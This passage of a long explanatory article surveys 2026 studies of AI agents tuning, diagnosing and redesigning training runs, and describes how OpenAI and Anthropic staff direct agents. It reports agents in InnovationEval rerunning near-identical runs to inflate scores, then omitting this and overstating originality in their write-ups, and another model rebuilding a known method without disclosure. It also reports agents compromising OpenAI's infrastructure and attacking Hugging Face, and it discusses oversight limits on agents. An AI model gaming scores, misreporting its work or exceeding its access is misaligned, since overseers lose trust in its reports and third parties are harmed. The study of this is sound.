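3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for the quality of all its proposals, so one lucky guess earns little. Repeated or invalid proposals earn the lowest reward.
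4. In the test, the agent sees results from medium-sized runs and proposes configurations for larger ones that it has not encountered.

Regret is the gap between the best available result and the best one the agent found, divided by the gap between the best and worst results, so a perfect score is zero. Training cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average regret from 0.247 to 0.035. Imitation alone cut it to 0.144, and reinforcement learning alone cut it to 0.190. The trained agent also beat random search, reuse of the best smaller-scale configurations, three older methods that learn from past tuning problems, and prompted models including OpenAI's GPT-5.

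This is good evidence that an agent can learn to extrapolate, but Guo and colleagues did not test the agent against the most relevant alternatives: the Step Law, μP and a human expert. They left out the Step Law even though the learning-rate task uses its experiments. The prompted models are also several generations old.

The agent gave a weak explanation for one of its good choices. From small runs, it had learned that the best learning rate was 0.00195 at 268 million parameters and 0.00069 at 429 million. For a model with 537 million, it reasoned that the rate should lie between those two values, with a slight increase because the run used more data. But 537 million is larger than both sizes, so extending the trend would give a rate below 0.00069. The agent chose 0.00195, which was close to the best available and gave a loss 0.67% lower than the untrained agent's choice. An expert who read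 only the explanation might have rejected a good setting.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues had the agent learn only from small runs in which the best setting was the worst one for large runs. The agent did poorly, though better than the strongest older method, and it recovered once the training data included some runs that were less misleading. A team that can afford only one large run finds out that its small runs were misleading only after paying for the large one.

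The models are also small. The 7-billion-parameter model appears only in the task where the agent picks a fine-tuning data mix from a list of candidates. The tests on initial training used models with 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters.

### Adjusting a run while it trains

A team can also watch the run and correct the settings as training proceeds. *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) gives part of this job to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4 receives the current settings, losses and other measurements, recent test results and the state of saved checkpoints. It also receives its earlier decisions, with the predicted and actual results of each. It then proposes a change or leaves the run alone, while training continues.

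The experimenters decide in advance what the Manager may change. In the language-model experiment, it could adjust the learning rate, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network to prevent memorisation) and the weight of a secondary task. It could not change the model's parameters, architecture, code or goal. Each setting had an allowed range and a limit on how far one decision could move it. A smaller model put the Manager's proposal into a fixed format, and an ordinary program rejected anything outside the limits. The program checks only those limits, so it lets through a foolish change that stays within them.

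Rao and Advani tested the Manager on runs they had deliberately spoiled. A small language model was trained on only 2,000 stories instead of 20,000, so it began to memorise them. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, under settings that made its movements either reckless or overcautious.

| Experiment | Spoiled run | With the Manager | Healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
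| Language model, validation loss (lower is better) | 1.971 | 0.900 | 0.663 |
| Reckless arm, share of safe successes | 0.121 | 0.764 | 0.695 |
| Timid arm, share of safe successes | 0.413 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

The Manager received the same instructions for both robot arms but made different corrections. For the reckless arm, it cut the learning rate and raised the penalty for collisions. For the timid one, it allowed larger updates and raised the reward for success. It left the language model alone at 46 of 57 decision points. In one further robot run, the researchers hid the Manager's earlier decisions from it. It intervened at all 24 opportunities, often before the last change could take effect, and the success rate was 0.656.

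Someone who knows the field would find these problems easy. Rao and Advani acknowledge that early stopping, the standard practice of keeping the version of the model saved before its validation loss began to rise, could also have helped the language model. They did not compare the Manager with controllers written for specific faults, which they expect would be simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable when the fault is known in advance. The Manager's list of permitted changes also contains expertise, because the Manager cannot apply a remedy that is not on the list.

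### Reading the metrics correctly

An agent that steers a run has to know what the measurements mean. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even recent models are weak at this. In its system, an agent adjusts reinforcement learning in stages. It trains a model for a while, studies the curves, and chooses new settings and a saved checkpoint to continue from. If a change goes badly, it can return to an earlier checkpoint. A second agent compares each run with the best completed one every fifteen minutes and stops those that seem unlikely to beat it.

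The models consistently confused two measurements with similar names. One is the share of updates that the training algorithm limits because they would change the behaviour of the model being trained too much at once. A high value suggests that training is pushing the model to change too quickly. The other is the share of answers cut off at the maximum length, where a high value suggests that the model needs room for longer answers. An agent that mixes them up may slow down training when it should have raised the length limit.

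Fang and colleagues added short human-written descriptions of twelve measurements to the agents' prompts, along with a guide to the hyperparameters. They then checked every observation in the agent's diagnoses from its best runs against the records and found them all correct. They did not run the system without the descriptions, so it isn't clear how much these improved the final scores. But the descriptions take little work to write, and someone who understands the measurements has to write them only once for each training system.

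The agents did better when they could see measurements other than the reward. In a smaller experiment with 200 test questions on music theory, the full system reached 61.5% accuracy, compared with 49.5% when the agents saw only the reward. The choice of agent mattered even more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, the system reached 39.5%, no better than the 44.0% from default settings without any search.

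In the main experiments, on models with 4 billion parameters, the system beat a fixed recipe that practitioners had tuned on other tasks. The gain was largest in music theory, where the system scored 82.2% and the recipe 65.8%. On the chemistry task, the system scored 40.5% and random search 39.4%, but with 500 test questions that gap could easily be due to chance. Nobody tuned these four tasks by hand with the same budget, so the results don't show whether the agent was better than an expert.

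The agent's ability to reverse its changes was important. In the music task, it tightened five settings at once and validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It recognised the mistake and loosened them, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. On a set of science questions, validation accuracy kept rising while accuracy on the hidden test set fell, because the model's answers had become too uniform. The agent detected this from another measurement and corrected it, whereas an automatic rule that followed only the validation score would have carried on.

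Fang and colleagues allowed sixteen attempts per task, and the searches used between about 4,000 and 10,000 GPU hours each. Sixteen attempts are feasible for small models but not for a very large run. The second agent, which compares runs in progress and stopped 62% of them early, could also stop a run that would have done best in the end. In the Muon experiments, the best weight-decay schedule gained its advantage only late in training.

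### Redesigning the network during training

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) gives an agent much more freedom. The agent reads the network's internal state during training, looks for things the network is failing to learn, and may change the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. It can write small programs and insert them as new layers, while ordinary training adjusts the rest of the network and determines how much to rely on each program.

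In one experiment on classical algorithm problems, an ordinary network handled the sizes in its training data but failed at sizes in between, even after training for twice as long. Adding program layers during training raised accuracy at those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent working on itself and raised its score on two mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%.

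doubleAI is a company reporting on its own product, and it describes the results as early signs. The longer training run is a useful comparison, because it shows that the gain did not come from extra training alone. The harder question for a supervisor is how to judge an agent with this much control. An agent that can change the training objective can make the training loss fall without making the model more useful, so the final test has to stay out of its reach. doubleAI expects people to set only the goal and the rules, which are the same planning decisions that the engineer kept in the overnight job.

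### Diagnosing faults from written procedures

Even with good settings, a long run can fail because of a bad cable or a bug in a library. Engineers often keep runbooks, step-by-step procedures for finding such faults. *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (2026), by Huang and Gu of the chipmaker AMD, describes runbooks written for agents. Each lists which measurements to query, how to interpret them, what to check next and which mistakes to avoid. An agent starts with the job's log, classifies the problem, and then examines either the hardware and network records or the detailed timing of the computation.

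In one case, a run on 192 GPUs slowed by 23% without any error message. The agent compared the timing of the slowdowns with network records from all 24 machines and found four with faulty connections. A new run without those four machines was 30% faster. In another case, the training software reported that two processes had crashed. The agent noticed one of them had recorded its own "crash" in its log, which a crashed process could not do. Power readings showed both had been working normally, and the fault was in the system that checked whether they were running.

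The runbooks also helped when the hardware was not at fault. When another run began to slow around step 450, the agent ruled out heat, power, network and storage problems. It then found that the model had started dividing work differently among its specialised parts, which required more communication between machines. An engineer who knew only the hardware might have spent hours looking for a hardware fault.

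AMD is describing its own tool, and Huang and Gu chose five successes without giving an overall success rate. Several cases needed repeated analysis and correction before the agent reached the answer. Huang and Gu say operators should still verify recommendations before drastic action, and their recommended setup prevents the agent from submitting or cancelling jobs. After a new kind of failure, they update the runbook so the next diagnosis is faster.

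Many faults can be caught before the expensive run starts. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check new models and training software. Some of its checks are simple but require a good understanding of how training can go wrong. One fills every parameter with an invalid value before loading a saved model, so that any parameter the software fails to load is easy to spot. Another trains for one step with a learning rate of zero and then exports the model. The exported model should match the original, so any difference reveals a fault in the conversion.

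Across five models and three training frameworks, Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent, meaning that training carried on and the loss kept falling. Silent faults also contaminated thousands of experiments in Li's dashcam study. In Plumbline, one agent chooses and runs the checks and looks for causes, but it can't change the standards for passing. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer approves the plan, decides on critical changes and confirms each problem. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer overruled the agents, which would have shown how much the reviewer's expertise contributed.

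Speed is easier to tune than quality, even on a large system, because a short test can measure how many tokens the hardware processes per second. *ATTUNE* (2026) uses an agent to tune speed, drawing on a catalogue of possible changes, the likely size of each effect, and lessons from earlier jobs. Separate software blocks any change that would alter what the model is learning, since the agent could otherwise speed up a run by making the task easier.

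### How far cheap trials can stand in for expensive ones

The first premise in the case for expertise was that some decisions cannot be scored automatically or retried cheaply. An expensive full run does not by itself make this true, because engineers can transfer a learning rate from a small model, measure speed in minutes and test much of the software on a few layers. The premise holds for effects that appear only at full size or late in training, and for the judgment that a trend in small runs will continue. Plumbline includes 100-step runs of the full model because some faults need its full depth or many steps to appear, but these runs would still miss a fault that takes 10,000 steps to appear.

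The experiments on agents are also much smaller than the largest training runs. Rao and Advani's language model had six layers. Guo and colleagues' largest tests of initial training, such as 0.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, took about 10²⁰ operations, by the common estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model whose size is public, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 300,000 times as much computation. It also used about 16,000 GPUs, over eighty times as many as the runs in AMD's examples. Companies seldom publish the size of their current frontier runs, which are probably larger.

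Much of the expertise for these jobs can be written down, as it was in μP, the twelve descriptions and AMD's runbooks. An expert is then needed less often, mainly when something happens that the documents don't cover. Agents are beginning to help with the writing too. In Plumbline, each diagnosis ends with a proposed lightweight check that would catch the same fault again, and a person decides whether to adopt it. The second premise concerns whether agents handle unfamiliar failures worse than experts, but none of these studies compared the two on the same failing run.

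## Developing a model or a new training method from start to finish

Whole projects allow a more direct comparison between agents and experts, because people have finished similar projects and published the results. Some of these projects use known methods to make a model good at a particular task, and agents can now complete many of them alone. Others involve finding a new training method or answering an open research question. Agents have done much worse on these, for reasons that differ between studies.

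### Post-training with known methods

After its initial training, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training is the further training that shapes its skills and behaviour. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and may continue with reinforcement learning. The methods are public, so much of the work is choosing, cleaning and formatting the examples.

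A coding agent can treat model development as ordinary software engineering. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent gains from training engineers' know-how. It used a benchmark that gives an agent a small base model, one target test, one GPU and ten hours. The benchmark included four base models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests in areas such as mathematics, programming and health. One version of the agent had only a command line, while the other also had written procedures and ready-made scripts for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records.

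The procedures resemble the advice an experienced engineer might give a new colleague. The agent must check how the test presents its questions before choosing a format for the training examples, and it must try a small run before a large one. After each evaluation, it reads fifteen random answers, decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format, and logs what it will try next.

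| Agent | Command line only | With the procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

Codex and OpenCode are programs that connect a language model to its tools. The base models score 7.5, and the versions their developers post-trained score 51.1 on the same scale. GPT-5.4 in Codex closed 36% of that gap without the written procedures and 45% with them. The weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained the most from the procedures. With them, it did about as well as GPT-5.4 did without them in the same program, so the written expertise made up for the difference between the two models.

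The size of the benefit is uncertain. On one of the four base models, GPT-5.4 in both programs scored about a point lower with the procedures than without them. On another, the score rose from 26.7 without procedures to 32.6 with the full set, but removing only the training procedures lowered it to 20.2. Either the procedures depend heavily on one another or results vary a lot from run to run.

Yu and colleagues also report that, without the evaluation procedures, the agent made an early gain on a health test, then kept the same data and tried new random seeds and training settings. With the procedures, it found the kinds of question the model still got wrong and wrote new examples for them.

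The developers' official versions are a poor guide to what an expert could do in ten hours on one GPU, since companies can spend far more on post-training. But the agents had an easier goal, because they could train a separate model for each of the seven tests, while each official version had to do well on all of them.

### More attempts, and a rule for choosing between them

*TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, describes a system that works on a fine-tuning task for up to twenty rounds. Two agents divide the work. The Researcher reads papers, looks for public datasets and plans each round. The Executor writes the code and runs it on a GPU cluster, typically training three to five models with slightly different settings. The Researcher then studies the models' wrong answers and compares them with those from earlier rounds.

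The rounds form a tree, in which each new plan branches off an earlier one. To choose which plan to build on, the system calculates a value for each:

*Q*/*N* + *c* × √(ln *P* / *N*).

*N* is the number of times the search has visited the plan, *Q* is the total reward from those visits, *P* is the number of visits to the plan's parent, and *c* is a constant. The first term is higher for plans that have scored well, and the second is higher for plans the search has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and *P* is 8. A plan that averaged 0.7 over five visits gets 1.02, and one that averaged 0.6 over two visits gets 1.11, so the search returns to the less explored plan. Because every plan has a score, a formula can determine when to go back to a neglected idea, which usually takes judgment.

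The system improved a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on all ten tasks. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the Researcher, the small model beat a general-purpose model over a hundred times its size on five of them. The largest relative gain was in writing clinical notes, where the score, which measures word overlap with reference notes, rose from 0.205 to 0.502. The large model scored 0.240. The small model had probably learned the expected style, which the large one had no chance to do. The gain was smallest on computer science questions, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, against 85% for the large model. Ma and colleagues found that progress was harder when the agent had to build a training set from scratch, as it did for these questions.

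They also compared the system with fine-tuning by human experts. On a molecule-design task, the system raised its model's score by 0.498, while the experts raised theirs by 0.189 and 0.139. On financial questions, the system gained 0.205, and the experts gained 0.025 with a simple recipe and 0.207 with a complex one. But the experts started from different base models, one of them with 32 billion parameters. Gains may be easier from a low starting point, so these numbers don't establish which recipe was better. The system's score is also the best of up to twenty rounds.

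Of the Researcher's 200 proposals after the initial baselines, 38 (19%) improved the result, compared with 3% in Karpathy's two-day run. However, Karpathy had already tuned the code that his agent was trying to improve. The agents also had a library of reliable data-processing tools, which again provided ready-made some of the know-how that an expert would otherwise have to supply. Without the library, gains on the two tasks tested were much smaller, and faulty data interrupted training more often.

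Dividing the work between agents may help. *AutoSFT* (2026), which describes another fine-tuning system, reports that an agent working alone settles on one kind of change and repeats similar recipes. The agent also fills most of its working memory with command output, which leaves little room for studying the data. To address both problems, the system has a separate agent run the experiments and four others examine the data, the failures, the training signals and the earlier rounds.

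*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes how LinkedIn uses agents to build models and move them between training frameworks. Automatic checks guide the agents' repairs, and the agents cannot decide on their own that a job is finished. An engineer reviews the result before full-scale training.

### Changing how a model learns

A new training method changes something more basic, such as the error that training reduces or the rule for adjusting the model's parameters in response to errors. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make changes of this kind. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training method in a research codebase and can check its ideas against a quick measure. The evaluators then run the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model on a test the agent could not run.

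A score of 0.1 means that the agent matched the codebase's original method, and 1 is the best conceivable result. A score of 1 is often impossible to achieve. On one task, for example, it would require predicting every word with certainty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of the six models, at 0.250. Across all the models, 124 of 290 attempts ended with a worse result than the original method. No people took the test, so the scores don't measure how far the agents are from an expert.

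Many of the agents failed to develop a better method because they never tried to. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning method alone and altered such things as hyperparameters, the length of the run or which versions of the model to save. These averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed the learning method averaged 0.226. Letting the models reason for longer raised the share of submissions that changed the method from 8% to 64%. More reasoning may also have improved the rest of the work, so the method changes may not account for all of the difference in the averages.

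### Looking for a method that people had found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The human result to match came from a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 GPU-hours, worth $9,000 at $3 an hour. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

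Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Sol's technique also made training much slower, so comparing the two methods after the same number of steps would overstate its benefit, because the baseline can train for more steps in the same time. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gains.

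Both agents got the excluded gains by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods look more original than they were. Someone who read only the write-ups would have been misled about both projects.

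An agent that finds nothing may have lacked a good idea or tested one badly. Tests of newer models could separate these explanations, because the models' training data probably included the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which is good evidence that the agents had trouble carrying out an idea even when they didn't have to think of it.

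However, matching SDPO is a demanding standard, because Epoch AI picked a paper that had succeeded, while many human attempts at a new training method presumably fail and are never published. Reproducing a published method can also be hard for people. The agents fell well short of one successful human project, but no human researcher worked on the task with the same GPU-hours, so the test does not measure how the agents compare with a typical expert.

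### Six days on an open research question

The main experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses two research questions that have no score, each the central question of an unpublished paper. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, at Princeton University, AISI and elsewhere, gave each question to an agent and had an author of the corresponding paper grade the agent's work as a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

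One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, to warn when their accuracy drops on new data before anyone knows the correct answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional GPU credit. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents.

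The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues supplied credentials, fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no help with the research. The agents did better than expected, since nine of eleven colleagues surveyed before the experiment had predicted errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

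Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. From the agents' records, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the work went wrong:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and took the negative results as settled. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal would work.
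- They responded to criticism without rethinking the research. AI reviewers had raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They did not start again when an approach failed. The agent working on tables had rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left and never tried a fundamentally different one.
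- They managed time and money badly. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one of the agents used the paid review it had been given.

The projects went wrong when an agent had to design a fair test of an idea, interpret a disappointing result and decide what to do next. These steps require research judgment, the ability to choose promising questions and methods and to drop failing ones before any score shows whether they work. The engineering was not the cause, and neither were the first hypotheses, which the reviewers found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agent on the personality project became less ambitious over time. Its reviewer, David Africa, wrote that its hypotheses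 "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Ordinary software could fix some of the other problems. A script can count pages or keep an agent working while it has money left. The search formula in TREX automatically returns to neglected plans, but it requires a score for each plan, and these projects had no reliable scores.

The agents were also more honest than those in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a stronger claim. Helper agents reported false results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The models and tasks differed, but one plausible reason is that the InnovationEval agents had a number they could raise by rerunning, while these agents had to persuade a reviewer.

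### How far the result can be trusted

The shadow evaluations come closer than InnovationEval to testing whether agents make these decisions worse than experts, because the experts had worked on the same questions. However, the original authors had months and used far more GPU time than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have made the agents succeed. The agents left much of their budgets unspent, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments.

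Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They recruited colleagues who disagreed with them and published the reviews and the experiment records, except for the records from the project whose original paper was not yet public.

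Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model at full capability. The same limits may have reduced Fable 5's performance in InnovationEval.

A reader's reply to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay about the experiment, raises the different objection that the experiment measures the language model and OpenClaw together. Keeping to a goal, dividing up a budget and deciding when to stop exploring could all depend on the surrounding software. If so, better software might fix the failures without a better model or a human expert. The bug in OpenClaw did force 14 restarts in the project on tables and five in the one on personality, and each time the agent lost some of its memory of the work.

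To test this explanation, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software. The new agent chose better data, including a dataset with real rather than artificial changes, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite mistake with money, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for the paper.

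This makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone was to blame. However, the repeat changed both the model and the software, and the team spent less effort adapting Codex. The team had also asked Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw set-up after some trial runs, without much success, but Fable 5 may have missed a better design. In *AutoTrainess*, written procedures raised scores by several points with the same model and tools. Similar procedures might also help with open-ended research, but someone would have to write down how to recognise a weak experiment.

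### How quickly the gap is closing

Both sets of experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and such results can date quickly. For example, the 2024 benchmark RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues cited several demonstrations in which agents beat the human baseline on automatically scored tasks, including speeding up the training of a small language model.

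In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested much newer models in December 2026. Their 45 research and development tasks have hidden final tests and allow an agent up to twelve GPU-hours. An agent's score is the share of the gap it closes between a working baseline and the best possible result. As in *AI4AI-Bench*, the best possible score is sometimes unattainable. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7%, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier. Progress was uneven, however, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about initial training. Yi and Gosai partly attribute the failures to agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or taking shortcuts, similar to what happened in the shadow evaluations.

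New evidence also bears on whether agents can learn from failure. Kirgis and colleagues had supported their findings with an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game. The models could keep notes on what they had learned, but did not get better even after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three of the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten games. An agent that learns from a lost game might also learn from a failed experiment, but the experiment is harder to interpret because its failure can mean that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak.

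The latest evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests that models still have weak judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the length of task that leading models can complete had been doubling every four months. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Because the models had to produce a design, this result is evidence of poor ideas or poor judgment of ideas, whereas the later runs of InnovationEval showed poor execution of a known idea.

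If this weakness persists, faster engineering will help less than it might seem. Kapoor and Narayanan explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If engineering takes half of a research project's time and agents do it a hundred times faster, the project finishes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If engineering takes 90% of the time, the project finishes about nine times as fast, and the share of time spent on the researcher's judgment rises from a tenth to more than nine-tenths.

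## Who directs the work inside AI companies

If researchers' judgment is becoming the slowest part of AI research, this should be visible first at the companies that use agents most. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how their staff work with agents. At both companies, agents do much of the coding and debugging, while people choose the goals and decide which results to pursue. It is less clear why people still make those decisions.

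### What agents do at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked.

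The figure measures how long agents run, including helper agents that other agents start. It counts time spent on dead ends the same as time spent on useful work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in monitoring runs and giving technical help. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the output.

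Technical help from agents seems to have replaced some advice from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers still need to know how the infrastructure works when something breaks, but they can now often get that knowledge from an agent.

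The tiny share of planning is harder to interpret. A plan for a month of training may fill one page, while the code for it fills thousands of lines, so planning would be a small part of the output even if agents did all of it. Agents also make some planning decisions in the middle of other work, for example when an agent fixing a training script decides which experiment to run next. The figure is good evidence that researchers seldom ask agents for high-level plans, but it doesn't show how good those plans would be.

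People at OpenAI also decide when to stop training. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident included an autonomous cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. Even if agents learn to plan well, a company has good reason not to let them decide whether their own training should continue.

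### What an intervention count can show

OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but that agents still needed a lot of steering on complex tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

To get these figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier review researchers' sessions with agents and sort the tasks by how long each would probably have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes the success rates more reliable for the remaining tasks, but those are likely to be the ones with a clear test of success, such as whether code runs. The rates are therefore less informative about open-ended research, where it may take weeks to learn whether an agent did well.

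Frequent intervention in successful tasks also doesn't show that the interventions helped. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 50, and people step in on 30 of the successes and 30 of the failures. The success rate is then 50% both with and without intervention. Even if OpenAI published how often people stepped in on failed tasks, the comparison would understate how much the researchers helped, because people tend to step in when a job is already going badly.

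Interventions also happen for different reasons. A researcher may correct an agent that has misread a loss curve, change the goal halfway through, or replace a method that would have worked anyway. A count of interventions includes a new user checking every step out of habit as well as an expert spotting a fatal mistake.

The number of experiments per researcher is similarly ambiguous. It rose along with the use of agents and reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, which could have let researchers run more experiments without any agents. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so its averages combine very different jobs.

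### Fewer interventions by the autumn

OpenAI published newer figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), for delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Better models probably explain part of the increase, but the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have become better at judging which tasks to delegate, which is a useful skill for a supervisor.

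*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. These results suggest that people are still needed for some execution as well as for planning. An engineer who understands inference code may still have plenty of execution to do, while one who mainly watched training runs has less.

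The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about. They also said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. In a separate survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that staff think agents can replace a large part of a team, though not all of it.

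### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a similar division of work. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because writing more code doesn't necessarily mean writing better code.

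Who wrote the code is weak evidence of who directed the work, because an engineer may specify every function and have Claude write it, or may give Claude a goal and accept whatever it produces. In one incident, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The engineer's main contribution was to assign Claude the problem, with access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two or three days.

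Anthropic also gives each new model the same optimisation task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean real training runs would become 52 times faster. But Claude did far better than the researcher on the same task.

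Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. As in the overnight job, people had already chosen the goal and written the scoring rules. The score ran from 0%, the performance of the weak supervisor, to 100%, the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people could not have learned this from a score based on small models.

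These tests are strong evidence against keeping an expert on decisions that can be scored quickly and reliably. For work that can't be scored this way, Anthropic tried to compare Claude's judgment with that of its researchers.

### When Claude's next step beat the researcher's

The comparison used real sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers and Claude worked together on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored badly on a test. It worked as follows:

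1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course for a while.
2. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

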